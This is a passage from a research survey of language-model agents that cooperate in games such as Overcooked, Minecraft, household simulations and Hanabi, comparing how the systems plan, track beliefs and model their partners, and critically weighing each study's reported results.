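CoELA and ProAgent have the model work out the order of subtasks again from the prompt at every decision. *CausalMACE* (Chai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead has GPT-4o write the order once, as a graph, for a team of two to six agents in Minecraft. The model lists the subtasks and draws an arrow from one to another wherever the rules of the game require the first to be done before the second.

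For the soup, arrows should run from each chopped vegetable to the pot, from the pot to serving, and from the plate to serving. Suppose the model adds an arrow from the onion to the tomato, perhaps because recipes tend to mention onions first. A team that follows it chops the vegetables one after the other and needs 20 steps instead of 16.

CausalMACE looks for such false arrows by replacing each rule in turn with its opposite, for instance that players can place a block they don't have, and asking the model again whether the arrow belongs there. If the answer never changes, the arrow evidently did not come from the rules, and the code deletes it. For example, reversing "the pot needs both vegetables" would affect the arrow from the tomato to the pot, but not the arrow from the onion to the tomato. The check only deletes arrows, so if the model left out the arrow from the plate to serving,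 the check can't add it.

The code then lists the paths through the graph and assigns each agent the one with the lowest "busy rate", the sum of 1/*d* over the agents already on the path, where *d* is the number of subtasks between an agent and the start of the path. An agent's contribution to the rate therefore falls from 1 when it is one subtask in to ¼ when it is four subtasks in. With Alice on the onion path, Bob would get the tomato path. Each agent carries out its path on its own, acting, observing and reflecting as it goes, so only the decomposition and the assignment are centralized.

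The baseline, VillagerAgent, is a 2024 system that also splits Minecraft tasks into a graph. Across building, cooking and escape-room tasks, teams of two agents completed an average of 57% of the work with VillagerAgent and 69% with CausalMACE. With three agents, the averages were 69% and 75%. VillagerAgent was still faster at cooking with three agents. CausalMACE divided the work more evenly in three-agent teams, with a balance score of 93% compared with 80% for VillagerAgent. Loads were still unequal when one path contained harder subtasks, because the busy rate is based on the number of subtasks, not how long they take.

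Chai and colleagues' ablation on building tasks with six agents is unusually informative because it varies decomposition and assignment separately. The table gives the completion rate, with the percentage completed per minute of the agents' working time in brackets.

| | Random assignment | Assignment by busy rate |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 52.7% (3.9) | 57.5% (5.3) |
| Graph as first drawn | 57.9% (5.1) | 60.6% (7.7) |
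| Graph after the rule check | 72.5% (7.0) | 76.0% (8.2) |

An unchecked dependency graph added only 3 to 5 points to the completion rate, and the check added about 15 more, so a graph evidently helps little while it contains false arrows. Assigning paths by busy rate added 3 to 5 points in every row and did more for speed, as expected of a method that spreads agents out. All of these results come from GPT-4o, and Chai and colleagues warn that smaller models are a poor fit because the check relies on the model's reasoning.

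Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2025) designed *CausalPlan* for smaller models. They ran ProAgent's loop on four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that even the largest often chose impossible actions, such as putting an onion in the pot before picking one up. ProAgent handles such errors by explaining them to the model and asking again, which fails if the model keeps making the same error. CausalPlan instead adjusts the model's choice of action, using a matrix learned from recorded games. The matrix records how strongly each feature of the state, and each previous action, leads to each next action. For example, "pot with two onions" has a weight of 0.9 for "put onion in pot".

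During play, the language model proposes several actions with probabilities. For each action, the code computes γ × (the model's probability) + (1 − γ) × (the score from the matrix), where γ sets the weight given to the model. It then converts the results into new probabilities and samples one action. If the model proposes no valid action, the code takes the action with the highest score in the matrix.

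Suppose Bob has empty hands, and his model assigns probability 0.6 to "put tomato in pot" and 0.4 to "pick up tomato". If the matrix scores for these actions are 0.1 and 0.8, and γ is ½, the combined values are 0.35 and 0.60. The softmax function converts these values into probabilities proportional to *e* raised to each value, so Bob picks up the tomato with probability 0.56, up from 0.4. The method makes illegal actions less likely but does not rule them out, and in this example Bob still chooses the impossible action 44% of the time.

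With the five trained agents as partners, CausalPlan raised the average score of Llama-70B by 22% and that of Qwen-14B by 29%. The ablation used the 8-billion-parameter Llama in Cramped Room. ProAgent's single prompt scored 110.7 points, and splitting it into one prompt for analysis and one for planning raised the score to 121.3. Adding the matrix raised it to 141.3, and then adding the fallback action raised it to 150.7. The two-prompt version is a useful control because it shows how much of the gain comes from asking the model twice.

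It remains unclear how much of the rest comes from causal knowledge. The matrix is trained to predict another player's next action in recorded games, so it may pass on that player's good habits as well as the rules of the kitchen. Nguyen and colleagues' method also needs game data for training, a disadvantage compared with ProAgent, which needs none. Because the matrix scores one player's next action, it affects the division of work only indirectly, through features that describe what the partner is holding or doing.

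### Searching through possible futures

*Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes DTPAgent, which simulates each possible action before every move and has no explicit list of subtasks. One copy of a language model predicts what the partner will do, using examples of the partner's earlier behaviour, and a second copy predicts the next state and the reward. After the first action, the agent's own simulated moves are random. DTPAgent runs ten simulations for each action and values the action by the best total reward among them, with later rewards counting for less. It then plays the action with the highest value.

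If Alice's model predicts that Bob will take the onion, the best simulated future that starts with the tomato delivers the soup after 16 steps, and the best one that starts with another onion delivers it after 20. With a discount of 1% per step, a soup worth 20 points is now worth 17.0 if she starts with the tomato and 16.4 if she starts with the onion, so she goes for the tomato. Alice and Bob divide the work as a result of this comparison, although no prompt assigns her the tomato. The example assumes that some simulation reaches a finished soup, which random play won't always do. Taking the best of ten futures is also optimistic, because one wrongly predicted soup can make a poor action look best.

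The tests paired DTPAgent in Overcooked with human stand-ins and with every other agent in the comparison. DTPAgent and three language-model baselines, including ProAgent, all ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. DTPAgent generally scored higher than these baselines and the trained agents. With the human stand-ins in the Forced Coordination layout, it averaged 108 points from one starting position and 54 from the other.

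Jing and colleagues replaced each of the two predictors in turn, either with random guesses or with a lookup of the most similar past situation. Performance dropped in both cases. They also measured the predictors' accuracy directly, a test that ProAgent's ablation did not include for its guesses about the teammate. The language model predicted the partner's next action correctly 50 to 62% of the time, depending on the kitchen, compared with 14 to 24% for the lookup. Even at that accuracy, its predictions improved the choice of action.

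Scores generally rose as the number of simulations per action increased from 1 to 20, so extra computing time can improve play. But if every simulation ran to the end of a 400-step game, with six possible actions and ten simulations of each, the first decision alone would take 48,000 calls to the language model. Jing and colleagues list the amount of computing as a limitation and suggest abandoning unpromising simulations early.

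## Systems that track the world and infer the partner's plan

ProAgent and DTPAgent play in kitchens where both cooks see every object. In a house with several rooms, a planner also needs a record of things it cannot currently see. In theory this record is the belief state, but language-model players rarely calculate probabilities and instead rely on text or data that the scaffold carries from one turn to the next.

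### Forms of record

The simplest way to keep a record of the world is to leave the raw history in the prompt. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) explains that the model must then work out the present state each time it chooses an action. The history keeps every detail but doesn't mark which lines are out of date. If an early line puts the cup on the table and a much later one shows Bob carrying it, the model has to infer that the cup is no longer on the table.

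Long histories also make useful information harder to find. The agent in *REVECA*, which runs on GPT-4o-mini, rates each object's relevance to the goal when it first sees the object, then plans from the three highest-ranked records. On ten housework tasks, a pair of these agents took 44 steps on average, compared with 54 when the prompt contained the whole memory. With 20 irrelevant objects added to the house, the averages rose to 53 and 89 steps, respectively.

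A model can instead keep a written summary and revise it. This is shorter, but an error in the summary can remain after the observation that would have exposed it is gone. Ramesh and colleagues found that models lose points in Hanabi when they have to keep their own notes. A third option is a graph, with nodes for rooms, furniture, objects and players, and links such as "cup on table". Code can then update one entry without changing the others.

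*SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compares these options on 1,172 questions about simulated homes in which one agent watches another. Each question is about what the watched agent can see, what it believes or what it will do. The table gives the average accuracy (%) over 14 question types.

| Model | No separate record | Written summary | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65 | 72 | 69 |
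| GPT-6 Astra | 62 | 60 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37 | 38 | 38 |

Neither format was better for every model, and GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse with either. The graph helped all four models give directions from the other agent's point of view but made them worse at judging what an obstacle hides. Yin and colleagues inspected the records and found errors about who could see what, and these errors persisted from one update to the next. The models still had all the original images when they answered, so the test shows whether a record helps a model reason, but not whether it can replace a history too long for the prompt.

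### When the partner moves something

The household experiment of Szlatincsán and colleagues shows how a record becomes outdated. Let *g* be a player's graph and *p* the set of objects now in its view. The update *U*(*g*, *p*) adds each object in *p*, or moves it to where the player sees it, and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Suppose Alice sees a cup on the bedroom table and goes to the kitchen, and Bob then puts the cup in a cabinet. Alice's graph still places the cup on the table, because she can't see it, and nothing in the graph marks this record as less reliable than a newer one. As the formula is written, even going back to the empty table would not correct the entry, because the update acts only on objects in view. She would have to learn of the change in some other way, for instance when she tries to pick up the cup and fails.

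*REVECA* calls a plan based on an outdated record of an object's position a false plan. Before acting, its agent asks the language model to infer where the partner has probably been since the agent recorded the position. If the partner is unlikely to have touched the object, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it asks the partner, and if the partner has touched the object, it discards both the plan and the record. Removing this check raised the average only from 44.2 to 45.8 steps, and from 53.4 to 54.6 in the cluttered house. Those differences are small for ten tasks. Outdated records were evidently a minor problem in a game with three to five subgoals, and did much less harm than an overloaded prompt. They might matter more in a longer game where more objects change hands.

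A model that notices a record is stale may still use it. *When Memory Lies* (2026) describes a single-agent test that measures noticing and use separately. The experimenters write notes about an 8 by 8 grid of safe cells and holes, then change some of the cells. The model first checks the notes against what it now observes, then has to cross the grid with the original notes, a filtered version or no notes.

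### A graph organised by goals

*LLM-Powered Decentralized Generative Agents with Adaptive Hierarchical Knowledge Graph for Cooperative Planning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents DAMCS, a system for playing a multiplayer version of Crafter, a simpler game similar to Minecraft. The team has to collect a diamond as quickly as possible, which first requires wood, a table, stone, iron, coal, a furnace and a series of pickaxes.

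Each agent keeps its own knowledge graph, and the agents share knowledge only through messages, which they use to update their graphs. Each time step becomes a node linked to the goal the agent was pursuing, such as placing a table. The goal nodes form a chain, with nodes for long-term goals above them. When the agent plans, it retrieves a summary attached to its latest goal instead of reading its whole history. Another part of its memory contains hand-coded crafting rules and lists what the agent still needs for its next item. Messages have set fields for what the sender sees, has, is doing and needs help with. Agent 1 leads, and each of the others helps the leader and the agent numbered just before it.

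The ablation used GPT-4o. The table gives the average number of steps until one agent had a diamond.

| Agents | Past actions only | Graph memory | Graph memory and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 335 | 140 | – |
| 2 | – | 150 | 121 |
| 6 | – | 141 | 85 |

The agent that knew only its past actions got a diamond in just 60% of its runs. It lost track of what it had done and, for example, placed several tables. The version with graph memory took less than half the time, but it also had the hand-written crafting rules, so the speedup can't be credited to the graph alone.

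Without messages, extra agents did not speed the team up, partly because they went after the same resources. With messages, two agents were 14% faster than one agent with the same memory, and six were 39% faster. Yang and colleagues report savings of 63% and 74%, but they compare the teams with a single agent that lacks the graph. The agents that exchanged messages also followed the fixed order of who helps whom, a convention that breaks the symmetry between identical agents. The experiment does not separate the effect of that order from that of the shared information.

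### A world model written as code

A language model can also write the rules of a game as a program, which ordinary search code then runs forward to compare moves. In Light, Xing and colleagues (2024), *PIANIST*, this world model has seven parts. The designers supply the format of what a player observes, and the language model writes the rest from a description of the game:

- the hidden state;
- the list of players;
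- the legal actions;
- a function that gives the next state and the reward;
- a function that works out which states look the same to a player;
- a function that guesses a likely hidden state from what a player has seen.

The last function takes the place of a belief state. If Alice sees an empty chopping board, the function might return a state in which Bob has already put the tomato in the pot, and the search would continue from there. The search averages the value of each move over hidden states that look the same to the player, so the plan can't depend on information the player lacks. In a game without talk, the code can simulate many futures without calling the language model at every step, whereas DTPAgent must call it each time.

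The search also chooses the partner's simulated moves, favouring those it rates highly for that player. It in effect assumes a competent partner, which Carroll and colleagues showed can hurt performance in a common-payoff game. Alice also cannot tell from the search which of two equally good plans Bob will follow.

PIANIST's only cooperative test was Taboo, in which one player gives clues to a secret word without using forbidden words. When the agent gave the clues, its partner guessed the word on the first attempt in 9 of 15 games. The partner did this in 8 games when the language model chose clues directly, 8 when the search used a correct hand-written world model, and 13 when people gave the clues. A one-game difference is no evidence that PIANIST's own world model helped.

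*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) adds a check on the guess about the hidden state by having the program replay the guessed history to see whether it reproduces what the player observed. Agents built this way outperformed a reasoning language model in a range of two-player games, including new ones. However, *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) finds that a program can accurately predict the results of random moves and still be inadequate for play. A rule that rarely comes up in random play barely affects the accuracy score but may decide a real game.

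### Working out which vegetable Bob wants

Alice can use Bayes' rule to infer from Bob's movements which vegetable he wants. At first she gives each vegetable a probability of 0.5. Suppose Bob steps towards the onions with probability 0.8 if he wants an onion, and with probability 0.3 if he wants a tomato, perhaps because he is walking round an obstacle. After one such step, her belief that he wants an onion is

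(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

A second step towards the onions raises her belief that he wants an onion to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.09) ≈ 0.88. If he then steps in another direction, which has probability 0.2 if he wants an onion and 0.7 if he wants a tomato, her belief falls to 0.67.

The figures 0.8 and 0.3 are Alice's partner model, and if they are wrong, she will become confident in a wrong conclusion. The calculation also assumes that Bob does not change his mind.

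Whether Alice should switch subtask depends on her belief about Bob's plan and on how many steps switching would waste. Suppose she has spent *s* steps on the onion, which don't help with the tomato, and let *b* be her belief that Bob wants the onion too. If she carries on, the soup takes 16 + 4*b* steps on average, as before. If she switches, it takes 16 + *s* steps when Bob wants the onion and 20 when he wants the tomato. Switching is therefore better when *b* is above 4 / (8 − *s*), which is 0.57 after one step, 0.67 after two and 0.80 after three. With a belief of 0.73 after one step or 0.88 after two, she should go for the tomato. Once she has chopped the onion, at *s* = 4, switching can't help.

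The rule assumes Bob will not react. If he is watching Alice and reasoning the same way, both will switch to the tomato and clash again, so two copies of the same agent still need a way to break the tie.

### Leaving the inference to the language model

*Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes CoBel-World, in which the language model updates its beliefs in words. The beliefs are short formal statements without probabilities, such as "Alice believes that Bob believes the apple is in the bedroom". After each observation or message, the model revises these statements and predicts both players' plans. It sends a message only if it finds a likely conflict or a fact that one player lacks.

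In the transport task, CoBel-World pairs running on GPT-4o delivered 85% of the objects, compared with 81% for CoELA. With DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 80% and 63%. CoBel-World used 64 to 79% less communication than the strongest baseline. The comparison is between whole systems, and CoBel-World agents also agree on a set of rules for the task before they start, which may account for part of the gain.

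More direct tests show two weaknesses in models' own reasoning about a partner. When Yin and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a complete text record of where everything was and what both agents had done, its accuracy on 280 questions rose from 61% to 87%. But even with this record, it scored only 45% on questions about how the other agent's beliefs should change after an object was moved. In 14 of these questions, the other agent could not tell which of several identical objects had moved, and the model kept that uncertainty in only five.

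The second weakness is that a model can predict its partner's action correctly and still fail to use that prediction in its own plan. Yin and colleagues built two scenes in which two agents must each fetch one object from a different cabinet at the same time, without talking. The rule was that the partner goes to the object it has seen. GPT-6 Astra correctly predicted the partner's choice in both scenes when asked, but when it made its own plan, it chose the same cabinet both times, and in one scene that was the partner's cabinet. Two scenes are only an illustration, but asking for a prediction doesn't reliably help, since it lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 combinations that Szlatincsán and colleagues tested.

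### A Bayesian tracker in a burrito kitchen

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) describes BayesBeliefAgent, which is designed to close this gap. Ordinary code tracks the partner, and a language model (GPT-4o or GPT-5.2) chooses the agent's next skill.

The hypotheses are a fixed list of jobs, such as preparing rice, washing plates or serving. Each job's starting probability is proportional to the number of times the partner has completed it in this game, plus one so that no job starts at zero. If there are six possible jobs and the partner has prepared rice three times and done nothing else, rice starts at 4/9 and each other job at 1/9. The code updates these probabilities after each move, as in the soup example. The partner's way of choosing moves is unknown, so the code uses the agent's own movement routine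 to estimate how likely each move would be for each job.

The language model sees the resulting belief in its prompt, but the belief also determines when the agent abandons a skill halfway through. This happens only if all of these conditions hold:

- the partner's recent moves, up to ten of them, have a combined probability below 0.04 under the job that seemed most likely before the latest move;
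- that job had a probability of at least 0.65;
- it had been the most likely job for three updates in a row;
- the agent has not interrupted itself in the last six steps.

Suppose Bob takes two steps towards the onions and then two in another direction. Before the fourth step, Alice believes with probability 0.67 that he wants the onion, which has been her leading guess for three updates. If he does want the onion, the combined probability of the four steps is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 0.026. This is low enough that she stops and replans, now believing with probability 0.63 that he wants the tomato. A single odd step would not have been enough. The threshold needs tuning to the game, because ten ordinary steps with a probability of 0.7 each also multiply to less than 0.04. The test does not calculate what switching would gain or waste, so the language model has to judge that.

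The burrito kitchen extends Overcooked-AI. A burrito needs a tortilla, boiled rice, and either steak or mushroom, which the cooks must chop and then grill. They must also wash plates and put out the fires that start if they leave food cooking too long. A game lasts 2,400 steps. The 12 partners are agents trained by reinforcement learning to favor or avoid particular jobs, in three groups: logistics (plating and washing), cooking (chopping and boiling rice), and sourcing (fetching mushrooms and rice).

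The baselines include ProAgent, Hypothetical Minds, and two agents trained in the game by reinforcement learning (GAMMA and TALENTS). Hypothetical Minds writes hypotheses about the partner in words and scores them by whether their predictions come true. The table gives average rewards in two kitchen layouts, with both BayesBeliefAgent and ProAgent running on GPT-4o.

| Layout and partners | BayesBeliefAgent | ProAgent | TALENTS |
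|---|---|---|---|
| Open, logistics | 1,533 | 732 | 1,212 |
| Open, cooking | 337 | 388 | 398 |
| Open, sourcing | 1,420 | 549 | 1,101 |
| Ring, logistics | 663 | 313 | 1,019 |
| Ring, cooking | 231 | 161 | 935 |
| Ring, sourcing | 506 | 271 | 1,237 |

BayesBeliefAgent scored at least about twice as much as ProAgent with the logistics and sourcing partners, but slightly less than ProAgent with the cooking partners in the open kitchen. TALENTS beat BayesBeliefAgent in four of these six settings. In a third layout, Forced Coordination, no language-model agent averaged more than 45 points. Scores also varied widely between games, with a standard deviation of 468 for the score of 663.

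The tracker was hardly better than ProAgent at identifying the partner's job. In the open kitchen, both were right almost 80% of the time. But when ProAgent was right, it still chose or continued an unsuitable skill in 41% of cases, compared with 20% for BayesBeliefAgent, judged by a table Goel and colleagues wrote in advance of which jobs go well together. With the logistics partners in the open kitchen, the agent scored 1,080 points when the language model wasn't shown the belief and interruptions weren't allowed. Showing the belief alone raised the score to 1,190, and allowing interruptions alone raised it to 1,405. The separate module therefore helped mainly by deciding when the agent should stop and think again.

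Replanning more often works about as well. In the same setting, an agent that replanned at regular intervals scored 1,490 with 43 interruptions per game, while BayesBeliefAgent needed two. With the cooking partners, regular replanning scored 515, against 337 for BayesBeliefAgent. The main advantage of the Bayesian test is therefore that it makes fewer calls to the language model. The tests also used only kitchens in which the agent can see everything its partner does. They did not cover partners who spend most of the game in another room, or people who change their strategy.

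### Training a model to hold beliefs

Training can instead build the beliefs into the player. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) starts from an actor-critic method. The actors choose actions, and a critic estimates future reward so that training can reinforce actions that turn out better than expected. The critic receives information from every agent, but only during training.

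One system adds a small network that reads a structured summary of what an agent has seen and heard, and passes a compressed version to the agent's language model, Qwen3-4B, and to the critic. During training, this network also predicts hidden facts about the task and the type of action the partner will take. After each game, code looks up the true answers in the game's internal state, and training corrects the predictions directly instead of rewarding the agents for correct beliefs. This gives the network feedback for every turn, even when the reward comes only at the end.

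Two of the six tasks take place in Minecraft and last four turns. In one, two agents with different tools gather wood, stone and iron. In the other, they build a bridge from opposite sides of a gap and must find out which pillars are safe. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Training | Gathering | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic without the added network | 78 | 81 |
| With partner prediction only | 84 | 89 |
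| With task prediction only | 89 | 85 |
| With both | 93 | 94 |

Task beliefs helped more than partner prediction in the gathering task, where an agent has to remember where the resources are, and in the other four tasks, which involve web searches and software tools. Partner prediction helped more in the bridge task, where the two halves have to meet.

These differences are uncertain, because the tests used only seven maps for gathering and three for the bridge, and results varied by about 4 to 14 percentage points between training runs. The ablation also lacks a version that has the added network but makes neither kind of prediction, so some of the gain over the first row may come from the structured summary itself, which the plain actor-critic agents did not receive.

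## Hanabi scores and the cost of remembering the game

Hanabi players cannot look at their own cards, so they depend on hints, whereas a player in a household game who is unsure where a cup is can go and look. Hanabi also has no routes to find or objects to handle, so a team's score depends mostly on how well the players use what they have heard, including what they can infer about why a partner gave a hint.

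Suppose the red pile has reached 1, and Alice points out the only red card in Bob's hand. Bob sees no red cards in her hand or among the discards, so nine red cards are unaccounted for: two each of ranks 1 to 4, and the 5. Only a 2 is playable. Taken literally, the hint gives the card a probability of 2/9, or 0.22, of being playable. But Alice can see the card and chose this hint over others. If she would give it half the time when the card is a 2, and one time in twenty when it is anything else, Bayes' rule gives

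(2 × 0.5) / (2 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.05) = 1.00 / 1.35 ≈ 0.74.

Bob should probably play the card. His calculation depends on his model of Alice, and her hint makes sense only if she expects him to read it as a cue to play. Hayler and colleagues report a game of miniature Hanabi in which Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 lost their only life because they made different assumptions about what a hint implies.

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much people's hints convey beyond their literal content. For every card played, they calculated the probability of failure from the hints and the visible cards alone, then compared the average with how often plays actually failed. In 425 two-player games from a public website, 5.3% of plays failed, which is 26 percentage points lower than the literal calculation predicts. If players had always chosen the card that looked safest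 on the literal evidence, 15.6% of plays would have failed. The website's community publishes a system of conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap. A partner who simply hints at playable cards also produces a gap, even without an agreed convention.

People gain most from hints that lead a player to play a card the hint did not touch. In one such move, the finesse, Alice points out Carol's red 3 while the red pile is at 1. Bob, who plays next, infers that he must hold the red 2 and plays it. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) found that when people played untouched cards after a colour hint, the plays failed 61 percentage points less often than a literal reading of the hint predicts. The difference was 14 percentage points for trained agents at the most convention-reliant of five levels. The study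 did not test language models.

### Seventeen models and three scaffolds

The broadest test of language models in full games is that of Ramesh and colleagues, from January 2026. Its 17 models date from 2024 and 2025. Each played ten fixed shuffles of the deck at every team size from two to five, choosing from a list of legal moves. The scaffolds differ in who keeps track of the game:

- The state-only scaffold (called Watson) shows the current position and what each player has learnt directly from hints.
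- The supplied-deductions scaffold (Sherlock) adds every colour and rank that each card could still have according to the hints, as worked out by the game engine. It also gives strategy advice and asks the model to calculate probabilities step by step.
- The own-notes scaffold (Mycroft) leaves the deductions to the model, which writes down what it thinks each player knows and gets these notes back on its next turn, along with the previous position and its own move ratings and reasoning.

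Suppose a player holds a yellow 2 and a red 5 and receives the hint "red". The state-only prompt records that the second card is red, and the supplied deductions add that the first card is not. The deductions don't account for discards, so the model still has to work out what the discards rule out.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally scored above 13 out of 25 even with the state-only scaffold. Other models generally scored below 10. The best averages were about 15 to 18. When given deductions, Grok-3-mini reached 18.0 in three-player games and 17.4 in four-player games.

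Experienced human players score about 18 to 23, and specialised agents that search ahead score above 23 in self-play. Ramesh and colleagues collected 80,699 scores that people logged on the board-game website BoardGameGeek, and the best models roughly matched the lower quartile of these. The models' scores include points from games in which the team lost its last life, so leaving out those points would widen the gap between the models and any agent that rarely loses that way.

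Giving models deductions and advice raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini by 2.7 points on average, but raised o4-mini's score by only 0.6. It lowered the scores of all but one non-reasoning model, by about 4 points for Grok-3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The non-reasoning models could follow a simple rule such as "always play the safe move", but they made errors when they had to calculate probabilities and often lost all their lives early. This scaffold changes several things at once, so it is unclear from the scores whether the deductions or the instructions lowered them.

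### When models keep their own notes

Ramesh and colleagues then compared how four of the best models scored when they kept their own notes and when they were given the deductions. Averaged over team sizes, scores were lower when the models kept their own notes, by about 3.7 points for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini and 1.2 for o3.

Supplied deductions had gained o4-mini only 0.6 points over the state-only scaffold, so it scored about 3 points lower with its own notes than with no notes. The state-only prompt still contains the engine's record of what hints have told each player, whereas a model keeping its own notes has to reconstruct what its teammates know. Cards also change position when a player plays or discards one, so a model that misses a shift will attach old hints to the wrong cards. On the next turn it treats that mistake as fact, and a game typically lasts at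 least 60 turns.

Ramesh and colleagues had o4-mini grade the models' notes against the engine's record for five five-player games per model. Grok-3-mini's notes scored 0.46 overall, and o4-mini's own notes scored 0.25. Both models did worse at integrating what had happened since their last turn (0.39 and 0.20) than at stating what players could deduce about their cards (0.57 and 0.33). The ranking matches the drop in game scores, but this is modest evidence because it comes from two models and an automatic grader. Some of the drop may also come from the much greater amount of reading and writing that the own-notes scaffold requires each turn, not from forgetting.

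One ablation seems to contradict this. When Ramesh and colleagues removed the deductions from the prompt of SPIN-Bench, an earlier benchmark, the average score rose from 14.5 to 15.4. The test used only Grok-3-mini and ten runs of a single five-player deal, so the difference could easily be chance. The prompt without deductions also still recorded what hints had told each player. The result suggests that Grok-3-mini made little use of the list of remaining possibilities, which it could partly work out for itself. It does not suggest that the model could do without a reliable record. With the supplied-deductions scaffold, which instructs the model to turn those possibilities into probabilities, it scored 16.1 on the same deal.

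More history can also lower scores. For *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (2026), Sun, Meng and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash in full games in April 2026. Teams averaged 2.8 points over 12 games with a transcript of the game in the prompt, and 4.2 over 18 games without it. Both scores are very low, and stronger models may cope better with a transcript.

The same study used a finesse position to test whether a model benefits from a graph of who knows what. The right move was to wait, because the hinted card was not playable yet. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it only about 20% of the time, whether or not the prompt contained the graph. When code used the graph to rank the moves and the model had to choose from the top three, it was right every time. Llama 3.1 70B was right in all 20 trials without the ranked list and in all 20 when it had to choose from the list, but in only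 10% when it could see the list and was free to ignore it. Correct information in the prompt did not reliably lead to the right move, as with the kitchen agents that identified their partner's job and still chose an unsuitable skill.

Notes are more useful when they contain plans. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), which uses a different environment, removing the scratchpad that Gemini 3.1 Pro had used to plan future turns lowered its coordination score from 17.5% to 13.1%. Gemma, a smaller model, mostly wrote one-line summaries of facts that its next observation would repeat.

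### Reading a hint and predicting how the partner will read it

*LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the hints players give in a five-player game. With each hint, the giver writes down its reason and predicts how the receiver will interpret the hint, and the receiver writes down its interpretation. Another language model then grades first-order theory of mind, which is how well the receiver's interpretation matches the giver's reason, and second-order theory of mind, which is how well the giver predicted that interpretation.

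Across 14 models from 2024 and 2025, first-order grades correlated with game scores at 0.76 and second-order grades at 0.58. Every model got a higher first-order grade than second-order grade, often by more than 15 points out of 100. Liang and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritize interpreting a partner's intent. But with only 14 models, the two correlations are too close to establish which skill matters more. A generally capable model may also do well on both the graded tasks and the game without one causing the other. Llama 3.3 70B got a first-order grade of 82 but scored 7 out of 100 in the game, while Qwen3-30B got 73 and scored 20.

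Guessing a partner's intentions can also hurt performance. Ramesh and colleagues built a scaffold in which several copies of a model propose moves from different angles and a final copy decides. One copy inferred the teammates' intentions from their past moves. Scores in two-player games varied widely, from 23 points in one run to below 10 in a few others, so the researchers removed that copy from the two-player version.

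### Training a small model

Ramesh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Before training, it made basic mistakes about who can see what. In one opening, it rejected a useful hint on the false premise that its partner already knew their own cards. It also treated every card as unplayable because all the piles were empty, when any 1 would have been playable. After it learnt to imitate games by o3 and Grok-3-mini, it hinted at the 1s and its partner played one. Imitation raised its average score by about 21%.

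Reinforcement learning on ratings of individual moves, starting again from the original model, worked much better. On deals the model had not trained on, its average score rose from 4.8 to 12.3 with supplied deductions and from 1.7 to 8.3 with its own notes, within about 3 points of o4-mini in both cases. The training rewarded good moves, with no separate reward for accurate notes.

The trained model also improved at some other tasks. In one guessing game, ten players each propose a number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. The players learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. The win rate rose from about 61% to 72%. On questions about the order of events in very long texts, accuracy rose from 37% to 44%. The share of competition mathematics problems solved at least once in ten attempts stayed at 73%. It is not clear that the model learnt cooperation as such, because during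 training with its own notes it also learnt to reason at greater length, which could help with both the guessing game and the long texts.

### Mixed teams

Nearly all these scores come from self-play. In one further test, Ramesh and colleagues put a single Grok-3-mini into teams of o4-mini, with each player keeping its own notes. All-o4-mini teams averaged 11.3 points, all-Grok-3-mini teams averaged 14.9, and the mixed teams fell in between. Adding Grok-3-mini raised the score by about 1.7 points even in five-player games, where it took a fifth of the turns.

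Agents that learn Hanabi by playing with themselves often do far worse with unfamiliar partners because they rely on private conventions. The language models had no such drop, but that doesn't necessarily mean they understood each other's signals. If both mostly act on the literal content of hints, they rely little on private conventions, and a stronger player will help by making fewer mistakes. The test covers only one pair of models.

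### Why scores from different studies don't compare

DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.2 out of 25 in two-player games with the state-only scaffold of Ramesh and colleagues, who also cite a SPIN-Bench score of 6 for the same model and team size. Liang and colleagues report 30 out of 100 in five-player games, equivalent to 7.5 out of 25. The first score puts R1 close to the best models of its time, but the other two are poor.

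The prompt is an obvious possible cause of the gap between the studies' scores, but it may not be the only one. When Ramesh and colleagues tested Grok-3-mini, it scored 14.5 with SPIN-Bench's prompt and 12.2 with their own state-only prompt. SPIN-Bench does not report how many games it ran or which deals it used, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to chance. Differences in how the code handles badly formatted replies could also matter, since Ramesh and colleagues found that DeepSeek models sometimes ignored the required format. A difference of a few points between models from separate studies is therefore weak evidence about which one cooperates better.

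### Models released in 2026

The turn-by-turn averages above all come from models released in 2025 or earlier. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (30 November 2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues instead gave newer models the rules and up to two hours each to write a program that plays Hanabi. Each model could run its program in self-play and revise it. The finished program then played without calling the model again.

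The table gives average scores in two-player self-play. In the last column, the model also received the first level of a written system of conventions that human players use.

| Model | Rules only | Rules and conventions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.9 | 18.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.0 | 20.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.7 | 21.5 |
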